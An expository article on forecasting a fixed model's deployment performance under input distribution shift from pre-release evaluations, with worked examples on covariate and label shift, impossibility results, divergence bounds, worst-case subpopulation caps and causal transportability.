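# Forecasting a deployed model's performance under input distribution shift from pre-deployment evaluations

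## What is being forecast, and what can change after deployment?

Forecasting a deployed model's performance under distribution shift means using tests run before release to estimate how well a predictive model will do on inputs that differ from those in the tests. Developers usually score the model on held-out cases with known answers and treat that score as a guide to later performance, but it is often a poor one. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) cites studies of medical imaging models that underdiagnose some demographic groups, clinical risk scores that perform worse when used at a different hospital, and language software that does badly on minority dialects. Whether a forecaster could have predicted such a drop depends on what changed between testing and use, and on how much of that change the forecaster could see.

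### The deployment risk

Write X for an input, Y for the outcome that goes with it, and f for the model, which stays fixed throughout. The evaluation distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs and outcomes from which the test data come. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that the model meets in use. A loss function puts a number on each error. For a model of house prices it might be the squared difference between f(X) and Y; for a classifier it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity to forecast is the deployment risk, the model's average loss under Q:

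deployment risk = E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]

With 0-1 loss, this quantity is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Ulichney and Coston call the same quantity the target risk. They treat the model as a black box, so f can be a deep network, an ensemble, or a language model that outputs scores.

Q is not well defined until someone specifies whose inputs count and over what period. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a product recommender that works all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Its risk in December and its risk in February are different quantities, so each needs its own forecast.

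It helps to split the risk by kind of input. The conditional loss, m(x), is the model's expected loss given the input:

m(x) = E[loss(f(X), Y) | X = x]

The deployment risk is the average of m(x) over deployment inputs. If there are finitely many kinds of input, it is the sum of q(x) · m(x), where q(x) is the frequency of x in Q. The risk under P is the same sum, but with the evaluation frequencies p(x) and the values m(x) had at evaluation. So the two risks can differ because the frequencies changed, m(x) changed, or both.

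Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones, so m(easy) = 0.05 and m(hard) = 0.40. Its developers test it on a mix of 90% easy and 10% hard inputs, but its users send 60% easy and 40% hard.

Evaluation accuracy: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%

Deployment accuracy: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81%

The model has become no worse at either kind of input, yet its error rate has more than doubled, from 8.5% to 19%. The second line assumes that accuracy on easy and hard inputs stays the same in deployment. If users' hard inputs are hard in some new way and the model gets 45% of them right, overall accuracy falls to 75%. An observed accuracy of 81% would not be enough to identify the cause either, because a fall from 95% to about 83% on easy inputs, with the mix still at 90/10, produces the same figure.

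### Why a held-out test estimates only the risk under P

A held-out test set contains examples that played no part in training. The fraction the model gets wrong is a sample mean, which Zhang and colleagues analyze as an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the population that supplied the examples, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n) for n examples. They calculate that about 2,500 examples reduce the standard deviation to one percentage point, and 10,000 give a 95% interval of plus or minus one point. A bound that holds at finite sample sizes, not just in the limit, requires roughly 15,000 examples.

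Q appears nowhere in this calculation. Suppose the developers in the example test their model on 10,000 cases from P. At 91.5% accuracy the standard error is 0.28 points, so they can report 91.5% give or take about half a point. The deployment accuracy of 81% lies some 38 standard errors away. A hundred times as many test cases would make the interval ten times narrower, around a number that is correct for P and badly off for Q. (Even for P, the guarantee weakens once developers choose among many models by their scores on the same test set, since the winner may owe its place partly to luck.)

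P can also cover only part of the population the model will be used on. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, so its test data include only approved borrowers. If the bank then uses its model on all applicants, the distribution changes even if the applicant pool does not. Ulichney and Coston study this problem of missing outcomes, known as selective labels, together with distribution shift. They note that it also occurs in hiring and in medicine, where an outcome is often recorded only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

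In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a technical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The announcement, *New Report*, draws a related distinction for language models between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still accuracy under P. It equals accuracy in deployment only if users ask questions like the benchmark's, in about the same proportions.

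That report's statistical model estimates how difficult each question was for 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, those estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. This complicates the easy/hard example, because if a forecaster asks people to sort deployment inputs into easy and hard, their labels may not match how difficult the inputs are for the model.

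### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). Kinds of shift are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates) changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome given the input, stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so P(Y|X) hasn't changed, but performance is still hard to forecast because m(x) can't be measured on cartoons using only photographs. The easy/hard example is milder because the test data contains both kinds of input and only their proportions change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists such changes separately, as sub-population shift.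 They count as covariate shift if the group can be identified from the input. If two groups of users type identical words but want different things, a change in their proportions also changes P(Y|X).

Under label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs given the outcome, stays the same. In an outbreak, for example, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. When 1% of patients have the disease, 7.5% of those with the symptom are ill. When 10% have it, 47% are. These percentages are also the error rates, among patients with the symptom, of a model that predicts "healthy" for everyone with the symptom, so m(x) changes substantially even though the disease has not changed.

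Zhang and colleagues offer a causal rule of thumb for choosing between the two assumptions. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the outcome, and label shift is natural when the outcome causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. Both can hold at once if the input fully determines the outcome.

Conditional shift means that P(Y|X) itself changes. Much of the literature calls it concept shift, particularly where the meaning of the labels has changed. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a program sorts news articles into local and world news, and a newspaper in another city adopts it. The same article can then have a different correct label. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over the years in a similar way. By this definition most label shifts, including the outbreak, are also conditional shifts, but they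 follow a known pattern that lets Bayes' rule give the new P(Y|X) from the new outcome frequencies. An arbitrary conditional shift has no such pattern. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any method that learns from examples, and says a remedy would probably require further training, possibly with newly labelled examples.

Real cases rarely fit only one definition. A textbook by Zhang and colleagues describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy because they differed in age, hormones, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. The textbook classifies this as covariate shift. But P(Y|X) also differed, because almost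 all the older men in the data had the disease, which would not be true of the men taking the test. Evaluating the classifier on a test set held out from the same samples would not have revealed either difference.

Sometimes releasing the model changes Q. The same textbook gives a hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender uses this pattern to decide on loans, all applicants wear Oxfords. This changes both the inputs and their relation to repayment, because Oxfords no longer predict it.

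### The same terms for a language model

For a language model, the input is everything the model receives before it responds: the conversation so far and the state of its tools, such as the files it can open, the search results it has received and any notes stored from earlier sessions. The outcome is a grade of the response, which may come from a reference answer, a human rater or a second model. If the grade runs from 0 to 1, the loss is one minus the grade. A language model may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next, so m(x) also averages over the model's randomness.

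The NIST announcement has an example of why m(x) matters. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on a given table problem than on a given logic problem, but their accuracy varied more from question to question on the table problems. Changing the mix of questions can move the average only if m(x) differs between questions, so the score on the table problems should be more sensitive to such a change, even though the two averages match.

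For a language model, covariate shift might mean a larger share of requests in Portuguese, or longer conversations than those in the tests. Conditional shift might mean that a question's correct answer has changed since the evaluation, or that users grade more strictly than the evaluation's rubric. Label shift fits less well because a grade comes after the response and cannot have caused the input, though it still works for tasks where Y is the correct category. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, classifies shifts by whether p(x), p(y|x) or both change, and its "label shift" corresponds to conditional shift as defined above.

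The same change can be classed as a different kind of shift, depending on what the forecaster records as x. Suppose a search tool starts to return worse pages. If x includes the pages, the inputs have shifted and m(x) may well be unchanged. If x includes only the user's words, m(x) has changed. In long conversations, the model's earlier responses become part of its later inputs, so two models released to the same users will not face the same Q.

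Whether evaluations of such systems predict their behaviour in use is an open research question. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), lists predictive validity among the properties evaluations should have, and includes the question of what evidence would demonstrate it in settings such as healthcare and education. One common reason applications are uncompetitive, according to the accompanying call for proposals, is that they propose a new benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument for its validity. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes most current explanations of language models' failures on unfamiliar inputs as after-the-fact accounts, and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

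### What the forecaster can see of deployment

Forecasting is easiest with some labelled deployment cases, meaning inputs from Q together with their outcomes. A pilot in one clinic or a release to a few customers can supply them. The forecaster can then estimate performance on Q with the same arithmetic used for the test set, and can check whether the model still gets 60% of hard inputs right. But such cases arrive late and are often expensive. A loan may take years to default, and somebody has to read and grade a chatbot's answers.

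Unlabelled deployment inputs are usually easier to get. A hospital considering a model already has its patients' records, even if it does not yet know the outcomes the model predicts. A forecaster can use such inputs to estimate q(x). In the example, the forecaster could count that 40% of them are hard and arrive at 81%, and more general methods for correcting a shift refine this step. But the forecaster cannot tell from the count whether the 95% and 60% accuracies still hold. Ulichney and Coston consider this situation, with labelled data from one population and only inputs from another. They assume that P(Y|X) is the same in both, and note that one cannot directly test this assumption with the observable data.

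Before any release, the forecaster may have no deployment data, only the evaluation data and guesses about Q based on similar products or a simulated deployment. The forecast is then more a function of the input mix than a single number. If h is the share of hard inputs, accuracy in the example is 0.95 − 0.35h, so each ten-point rise in that share lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. A forecaster with no idea of h can predict only that accuracy will lie between 60% and 95%, and even that range assumes that the accuracy rates on easy and hard inputs stay the same after deployment.

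## Can past evaluation data settle future performance without assumptions?

Past evaluation data cannot settle future performance without assumptions. A forecaster could know the exact evaluation distribution and every input the model will receive after release, and still be unable to work out its deployment accuracy. The forecaster also has to assume how outcomes in deployment relate to outcomes in evaluation, because that relationship can't be determined from either set of data. Assuming only that the change between evaluation and deployment is limited in size gives a range of accuracies, which may be too wide to be useful.

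### Two deployments with the same evidence

Suppose a forecaster has a yes/no classifier f and knows all of P, so there is no sampling error, and the whole distribution of deployment inputs, q(x), but has no deployment outcomes. In one possible deployment, world A, the correct answer to every input is the one f gives, so f's accuracy is 100%. In another, world B, the correct answer is always the opposite, so its accuracy is 0%.

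The two worlds have the same P and the same q(x), so the forecaster sees the same evidence in both. Any estimation method therefore gives the same forecast, say *a*%. That forecast is wrong by *a* percentage points in world B and by 100 − *a* in world A. These errors add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help, because its distribution is the same in both worlds and the average errors still add up to at least 100. More data doesn't help either, because the forecaster already has unlimited data on everything except deployment outcomes.

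World B is far-fetched, but the same problem arises with more realistic pairs of worlds. In the easy/hard example, deployment accuracy was 81% or 75%, depending on how hard the users' hard inputs were. Any single forecast is off by at least three percentage points in at least one of these cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). They call accuracy identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only one value. They show that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is identifiable if and only if the evidence is compatible with only one P(Y|X) in deployment. If there is only one, averaging the classifier's probability of error over the inputs gives its error rate. If there are two, a classifier could answer "no" wherever the first makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever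 the first makes it less likely. Its error rate would be strictly higher under the first.

That proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two worlds, so it does not show that every model's performance is impossible to forecast. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin will be right half the time in any deployment. For a model that someone would want to release, though, the forecaster would need a reason to think the differences between the possible worlds cancel out.

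It follows that no estimation method works for every kind of shift, even if the only candidates are covariate shift and label shift. The symptom discussed earlier occurs in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If 1% of people in the evaluation data are ill, then 10.7% have the symptom, and a model that predicts "healthy" for everyone has an error rate of 1%. In deployment, the forecaster sees the symptom in 17% of people. Under label shift, 10% of people are now ill, so the error rate is 10%. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness is still 7.5% with the symptom and 0.2% without it, so the error rate is about 1.5%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost seven, and no amount of additional unlabelled data would show which is right.

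Garg and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with inputs drawn from two bell curves, and claim that the two forecasts differ for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because both assumptions give the same error rate if the evaluation data are evenly balanced and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves. But one classifier for which the forecasts differ is enough to show the conflict.

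Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) gave an earlier, related result in machine learning theory in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They asked whether an algorithm can learn a good classifier for deployment from labelled evaluation-type data and unlabelled deployment inputs. In one of their constructions, the inputs are finely spaced points on a line. The labelled data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with outcome 0, and the deployment inputs occupy the even-numbered points. The deployment outcomes are all 1 in one case and all 0 in the other. Any classifier's deployment error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong on at least half the inputs in one of them. A forecaster with the same data can't tell whether a classifier that always answers 0, and so has a perfect test score, will have a deployment accuracy of 0% or 100%.

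Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because no input occurs in both evaluation and deployment and so there is none on which P(Y|X) could differ. The assumption normally comes with overlap, the condition that every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in the evaluation data, but adding this condition would not solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that it would be satisfied if the even-numbered points had a very small weight in the labelled data. A sample of realistic size would still almost never contain one. They add that when possible inputs far outnumber the cases in any sample, the same input is unlikely to appear in both evaluation and deployment, and then almost any pattern of outcomes is consistent with covariate shift. For such inputs, which include photographs and free text, covariate shift helps a forecaster only when combined with a further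 assumption, for example that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

### A bound with a term nobody can measure in advance

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known upper bound on deployment risk. Let H be the set of predictors under consideration, including f. Leaving aside sampling error, the bound is:

deployment risk ≤ evaluation risk + ½d + λ

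Here d is a divergence between the two input distributions. Any two predictors in H disagree at some rate on evaluation inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of evaluation error and deployment error that any one predictor in H achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best shared predictor h*.

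1. Wherever f is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or f and h* disagree. So the deployment error of f is at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree in deployment.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in evaluation plus ½d.
3. When f and h* disagree in evaluation, at least one of them is wrong. So that rate is at most the evaluation error of f plus the evaluation error of h*.

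Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* combining to make λ.

A test set gives an estimate of the evaluation risk. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, since disagreement between two predictors does not depend on the right answer. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, and the more accurate it is, the larger d is. But λ includes an error rate in deployment, and measuring that requires deployment outcomes.

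The odd-and-even construction shows how much the bound can depend on λ. Suppose there are 1,000 points of each kind, and H contains the predictors that answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The classifier that always answers 0 has an evaluation error of zero. Half the divergence is 0.001, because any interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. If the deployment outcomes are all 0, λ is 0 and the bound is 0.001. If they are all 1, the lowest total error for any cut-off is 0.999, so λ is 0.999 and the bound is 1. The evaluation error and the divergence are the same in both cases, so λ cannot be estimated reliably without deployment outcomes.

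People who rely on the bound therefore assume that λ is small, sometimes with good reason. Ben-David and colleagues argue that parts of speech and positive or negative sentiment are largely stable across kinds of text because they depend on general properties of language. That is a judgement about the subject matter, and a forecaster could be wrong about it without any sign in the inputs. *Impossibility Theorems* shows that learning requires both λ and d to be small, and that assuming covariate shift does not remove either requirement.

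The bound can be loose even when λ is zero. In the easy/hard example, the share of hard inputs rises from 10% to 40%. If H contains two predictors that disagree on exactly the hard inputs, ½d is at least 0.30 and the bound is at least 38.5%, compared with an actual error rate of 19%. The divergence allows for the worst errors that any predictor in H could make on the inputs that became more common, but this model gets most of those inputs right.

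### What a limit on the size of the change buys

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a two-worlds result for classifiers that return several plausible labels when unsure. A classifier that returns every label is always safe, just as a forecast of "between 0% and 100%" is always correct. They also name some assumptions under which their impossibility result would not apply, including covariate shift, label shift, and a cap on how much more frequent any combination of input and outcome can become.

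Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use a cap of this kind to define a worst-case loss that developers can estimate before release. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the evaluation population, and look for the one on which the model does worst. If α is 20%, nothing in such a subpopulation can be more than five times as frequent as it was in evaluation. The forecaster also chooses the attributes Z that may define a subpopulation. These might be only age and race, or the whole input together with its outcome, which is the most cautious choice. After the losses of cases with the same Z are averaged, the worst-case loss is the average over the 20% of the evaluation population with the highest losses. In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value-at-risk and is used to measure the risk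 of a portfolio.

Apply the factor of five to the running example, starting from an evaluation accuracy of 91.5%.

Suppose first that Z records only whether an input is easy or hard, and that accuracy stays at 95% on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones. The worst deployment has as many hard inputs as the cap allows, which is 5 × 10% = 50%.

Lowest accuracy: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%

If any subpopulation of cases can become up to five times as common in deployment, the cases the model gets wrong can grow from 8.5% of the evaluation data to 5 × 8.5% = 42.5% of deployment cases.

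Lowest accuracy: 1 − 0.425 = 57.5%

At the other extreme, deployment might contain only easy inputs, or only cases that the model gets right. The full ranges are therefore 77.5% to 95% and 57.5% to 100%, respectively.

Both calculations use the same test results and the same cap, but one lower bound is 20 points lower because it drops the assumption that accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose the deployment mix is again 60% easy and 40% hard, but the model now gets 62.5% of easy inputs and 50% of hard inputs right. Overall accuracy is 57.5%, and no kind of case has become more than five times as frequent. A forecaster who counted the hard inputs and assumed that accuracy within each group was unchanged would have predicted 81%.

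The covariate shift assumption alone would not justify the narrower range either. If each input has one correct answer and the model always gives it the same response, the input determines whether the model is right. The hard inputs it gets wrong could then become more common than the hard inputs it gets right, with P(Y|X) unchanged. To get 77.5%, the forecaster has to assume that the model's average accuracy on "hard" inputs is the same in deployment as in the test.

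The evaluation data cannot show what the cap should be, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| Largest increase in frequency | Lowest accuracy, easy/hard mix changes | Lowest accuracy, any subpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 times | 88% | 83% |
| 5 times | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| 10 times | 60% | 15% |
| 20 times | 60% | 0% |

Li and colleagues suggest setting α by the size of the smallest group that matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the rarest combination of race and age over 50 makes up 5% of patients, which corresponds to a factor of 20. With that factor, the wider range for the running example would include every possible accuracy. Li and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the lowest acceptable performance. If developers need at least 75% accuracy, the model in the example can tolerate a factor of about 5.7 when only the mix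 of easy and hard inputs changes, and about 2.9 when any subpopulation can grow. No finite factor covers an input that never occurred in evaluation, so none of these figures would apply to cartoons if the tests used only photographs.

When Z records more than whether an input is easy or hard, the average loss for each value of Z is unknown, because the test set gives only individual losses. Li and colleagues fit a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from Z. They then use it to find the worst subpopulation in another part, and correct for its errors. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, had earlier trained models to do well on the worst subpopulation. Measuring the worst case for a finished model is a more modest aim than training for it, and scales more easily to large neural networks.

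### Equal test scores, different models

The evidence has the same gap when the deployment is fixed and developers must choose between models. Suppose a second model gets 92% of easy inputs and 87% of hard inputs right. It scores 91.5% on the 90/10 test mix, the same as the original model, but 90% on the 60/40 deployment mix, nine points more than the original.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily transmission rate and the number of days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus one divided by the number of infectious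 days. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 5 infectious days and a rate of 0.15 with 20 days both give growth of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. In the standard equations, the first pair of values gives a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second gives a peak of about 30%.

Real data can leave the same freedom. D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. People tend to inherit some genetic variants together in clusters, which makes the variants within a cluster nearly interchangeable as predictors. Each score used a different selection of variants from these clusters. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation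 between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the score with the best British result would have been little better than picking at random.

Neural networks that score alike on the usual test data can perform differently on shifted data because of an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets their initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the seed. The copies scored 75.9% on the usual test images, give or take 0.11 points, yet the study found substantial ambiguity about how such models would perform on shifted images. This problem, called underspecification, differs from the more familiar failure in which a model learns a misleading clue from its training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one diagnostic model came to rely on the ink.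 Relying on the ink improves a model's accuracy on those photographs, so a second copy should fail in much the same way. With underspecification, one copy may fail where another does not, so a forecast checked on one trained model may not hold for the next version, even if the developers change only the seed.

If the easy/hard mix can change by up to a factor of five, the original model's accuracy cannot fall below 77.5%, and the rival's cannot fall below 89.5%. Distinguishing the models this way requires accuracy figures for each group and the assumption that those figures will hold. If any subpopulation can grow by the same factor, the lowest accuracy is 57.5% for both models, because that calculation uses only the overall error rate. A forecaster who knows only the test score of 91.5% and the factor of five can therefore guarantee no more than 57.5% accuracy.

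## Which part of the input–output relation must stay stable?

To forecast more than a worst-case range, a forecaster has to assume that some part of the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in P and Q. The most familiar stability assumption is that P(Y|X) stays the same, but forecasting a single model's risk only requires the model's average loss at each input to stay the same. Other assumptions fix a different part of the relation, such as P(X|Y), and can give a different forecast from the same data.

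### The loss of one model

If P(Y|X) stays the same and there is overlap, a forecaster who knows q(x) can compute the deployment risk of any model under any loss function. This is useful for comparing many candidates, or for choosing the metric later. For one finished model, the deployment risk is the average of m(x) over deployment inputs, so it is enough for m(x) to stay the same.

The difference is easy to see for a model that predicts house prices and has squared error as its loss. Its conditional loss has two parts:

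m(x) = (f(x) − E[Y|X = x])² + Var(Y|X = x)

For a model that predicts house prices, the expected squared error m(x) on houses of kind x is the squared gap between the prediction and their average price, plus the variance of prices around that average. Suppose the model predicts $300,000 for a kind of house that sells for $310,000 on average. If the average falls to $290,000 and the variance stays the same, P(Y|X) has changed but m(x) hasn't, because the prediction is still $10,000 from the average.

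The loss can also change while the average outcome for a given input stays the same. Suppose the prediction of $300,000 equals the average price, and prices have a standard deviation of $20,000. If the standard deviation doubles to $40,000 and the average stays at $300,000, the mean squared error quadruples. A forecaster who had checked only that average prices were stable would have predicted no change. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) describes cases of this kind, in which the outcome is a fixed function of the input plus noise, and only the noise differs between data sets. Knowing that the function is the same helps in learning it from both data sets, but doesn't determine the loss.

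With a yes-or-no outcome and 0-1 loss, m(x) and P(Y|X) either both change or both stay the same. This is because m(x) is the probability that the answer differs from the model's, which determines the whole distribution when there are only two possible answers. With three or more classes, P(Y|X) can change while m(x) stays the same. If a model calls a certain kind of photograph "cat" and is right 90% of the time, its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the other 10% are dogs or foxes.

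### Average loss within groups

The 81% forecast in the easy/hard example used the coarser assumption that the model's average loss within each group stays the same. This assumption avoids estimating m(x) for every photograph or text, and it allows errors to fall on different inputs within a group as long as the group's average loss doesn't change.

Group averages can change even when m(x) is stable. Suppose half the hard inputs in the evaluation are tables, on which the model is right 70% of the time, and half are long documents, on which it is right 50% of the time, giving the 60% average for hard inputs. If long documents make up 80% of the hard inputs in deployment, accuracy on hard inputs drops to 54% and overall accuracy is 78.6% instead of 81%, even though m(x) hasn't changed for any input. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each. With 1,000 hard test cases,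 the standard error of the 60% is about 1.5 points. Splitting them into 20 subgroups of 50 raises the standard error to about 7 points in each subgroup.

The model's stated confidence can also define the groups. If answers given with 80–90% confidence were right 83% of the time in evaluation, a forecaster can assume that this rate will hold in deployment, do the same for the other confidence bands, and count how many deployment answers fall in each. Several methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs build on this idea.

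The coarsest choice is to put all inputs in one group, which means assuming that the overall loss won't change. Anyone who quotes a test score as a forecast is assuming this. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) calls a predictor "risk-invariant" if it has the same expected loss on every distribution in some set. Its performance on those distributions would be trivial to forecast, but a forecaster needs a reason to believe that a given model is risk-invariant.

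### Label shift, with numbers

Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same. A fixed model's answer depends only on the input, so its error rates on positives and on negatives also stay the same. The calculation below requires only that these error rates be stable, which is a weaker condition than a stable P(X|Y).

Suppose a diagnostic model is right on 98% of negatives and 70% of positives, and 5% of the evaluation cases are positive.

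Evaluation accuracy: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 96.6%

Positive predictions in evaluation: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 5.4%

In deployment, the forecaster has no outcomes but sees that the model now flags 15.6% of cases. This is not the share of positives, since the model misses some positives and flags some negatives. Writing π for the true share:

0.70π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.156

π = (0.156 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 20%

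Deployment accuracy: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 92.4%

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They replace the two error rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each true class, and invert it. They note that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since the 1960s. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as label shift holds, every class present in deployment also occurs in the evaluation data, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last condition means the model must flag positives and negatives at different rates.

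The estimate of π is more precise when the rates at which the model flags positives and negatives are further apart. With 1,000 deployment inputs, the standard error of the 15.6% rate of positive predictions is about 1.1 points. Dividing by 0.68, the difference between the two flagging rates, gives a standard error of 1.7 points for π, which becomes about half a point for accuracy if the two error rates are known exactly. If the model flagged 30% of positives and 20% of negatives, the divisor would be 0.10, and any error in the rate of positive predictions would become ten times as large in π.

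The same observation gives another forecast if the link between predictions and correctness stays the same. In evaluation, 65% of the positive predictions and 98.4% of the negative ones were right. If those rates held, deployment accuracy would be 93.2%, less than a percentage point above the label-shift forecast. But 11% of cases would be positive, compared with 20% under the label-shift forecast, and the model would miss positives in 1.3% of all cases, compared with 6%. A hospital worried about missed diagnoses would therefore care a lot about which assumption was right.

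### What causal knowledge adds

The textbook rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when inputs cause outcomes and label shift when outcomes cause inputs, based on an argument about mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues call P(effect|cause) the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect, and assume that it carries no information about how often each cause occurs. So if the frequency of the causes changes, there is no particular reason to expect the mechanism to change too.

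When a model predicts how cells splice genetic material from a genomic sequence, the input is the cause. The basic splicing machinery may be much the same across species whose sequences differ, so P(Y|X) could carry over from one species to another. In handwritten digit recognition, the label is the cause. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image, so the stable mechanism is P(X|Y). If 7s become more common, P(Y|X) changes for every image that could be a 7 or a 1. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers work in this "anticausal" direction, predicting a cause from its effects.

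The causal direction also affects how much a forecaster can learn from unlabelled inputs. In the anticausal case, the input distribution depends on the outcome frequencies, so the forecaster could infer the 20% from the rate of positive predictions. In the causal case, under the same assumption about mechanisms, a change in the input distribution is no evidence about whether P(Y|X) has changed.

Many models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs, for example smoking and a cough to predict lung disease. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyzes this setting. If only the frequency of smoking changes, P(Y|X) stays the same. If something changes how often the disease produces a cough, P(Y|X) changes, because a cough is now stronger or weaker evidence of disease. So a forecaster who assumes covariate shift also makes a claim about where the change entered the causal chain.

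Besides drawing the arrows, the analyst must therefore say which mechanisms may differ between populations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, mark these possible differences on a causal diagram. The analyst assumes that the mechanism of any unmarked variable is the same in both populations, so if every variable is marked, nothing carries over from one to the other. They use these diagrams to decide when a result is transportable, meaning that the analyst can compute it for a new population from the old results plus observations of the new population. They focus on treatment effects measured in experiments, but note that the method also applies to statistical findings.

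In one of their examples, researchers want to apply a result from Los Angeles to New York, where the age distribution is different. If the effect in each age group is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. If they had instead recorded language proficiency, they would have only a proxy for age that has no influence on the outcome. If New Yorkers then had the same age distribution but learned the language younger, the Los Angeles result would apply to New York without any correction.

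For example, suppose a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. The evaluation data have equal numbers of each but record only a language score, which is high for 80% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones. Accuracy is then 80% among high scorers, 67.5% among low scorers, and 75% overall. In deployment, 72% of patients have high scores, up from 60% in the evaluation data.

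- Averaging the two accuracies with the new shares gives 76.5%.
- If ages are the same and people have simply become more proficient, the true accuracy is 75%.
- If the link between age and score is the same, 80% of the patients must now be younger, and the true accuracy is 84%.

The standard correction is wrong in both cases because it assumes that the model's accuracy at a given language score is the same in both populations, and it isn't. The forecaster can't discover this from the scores and the evaluation results. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, since the analyst has to know where the populations might differ.

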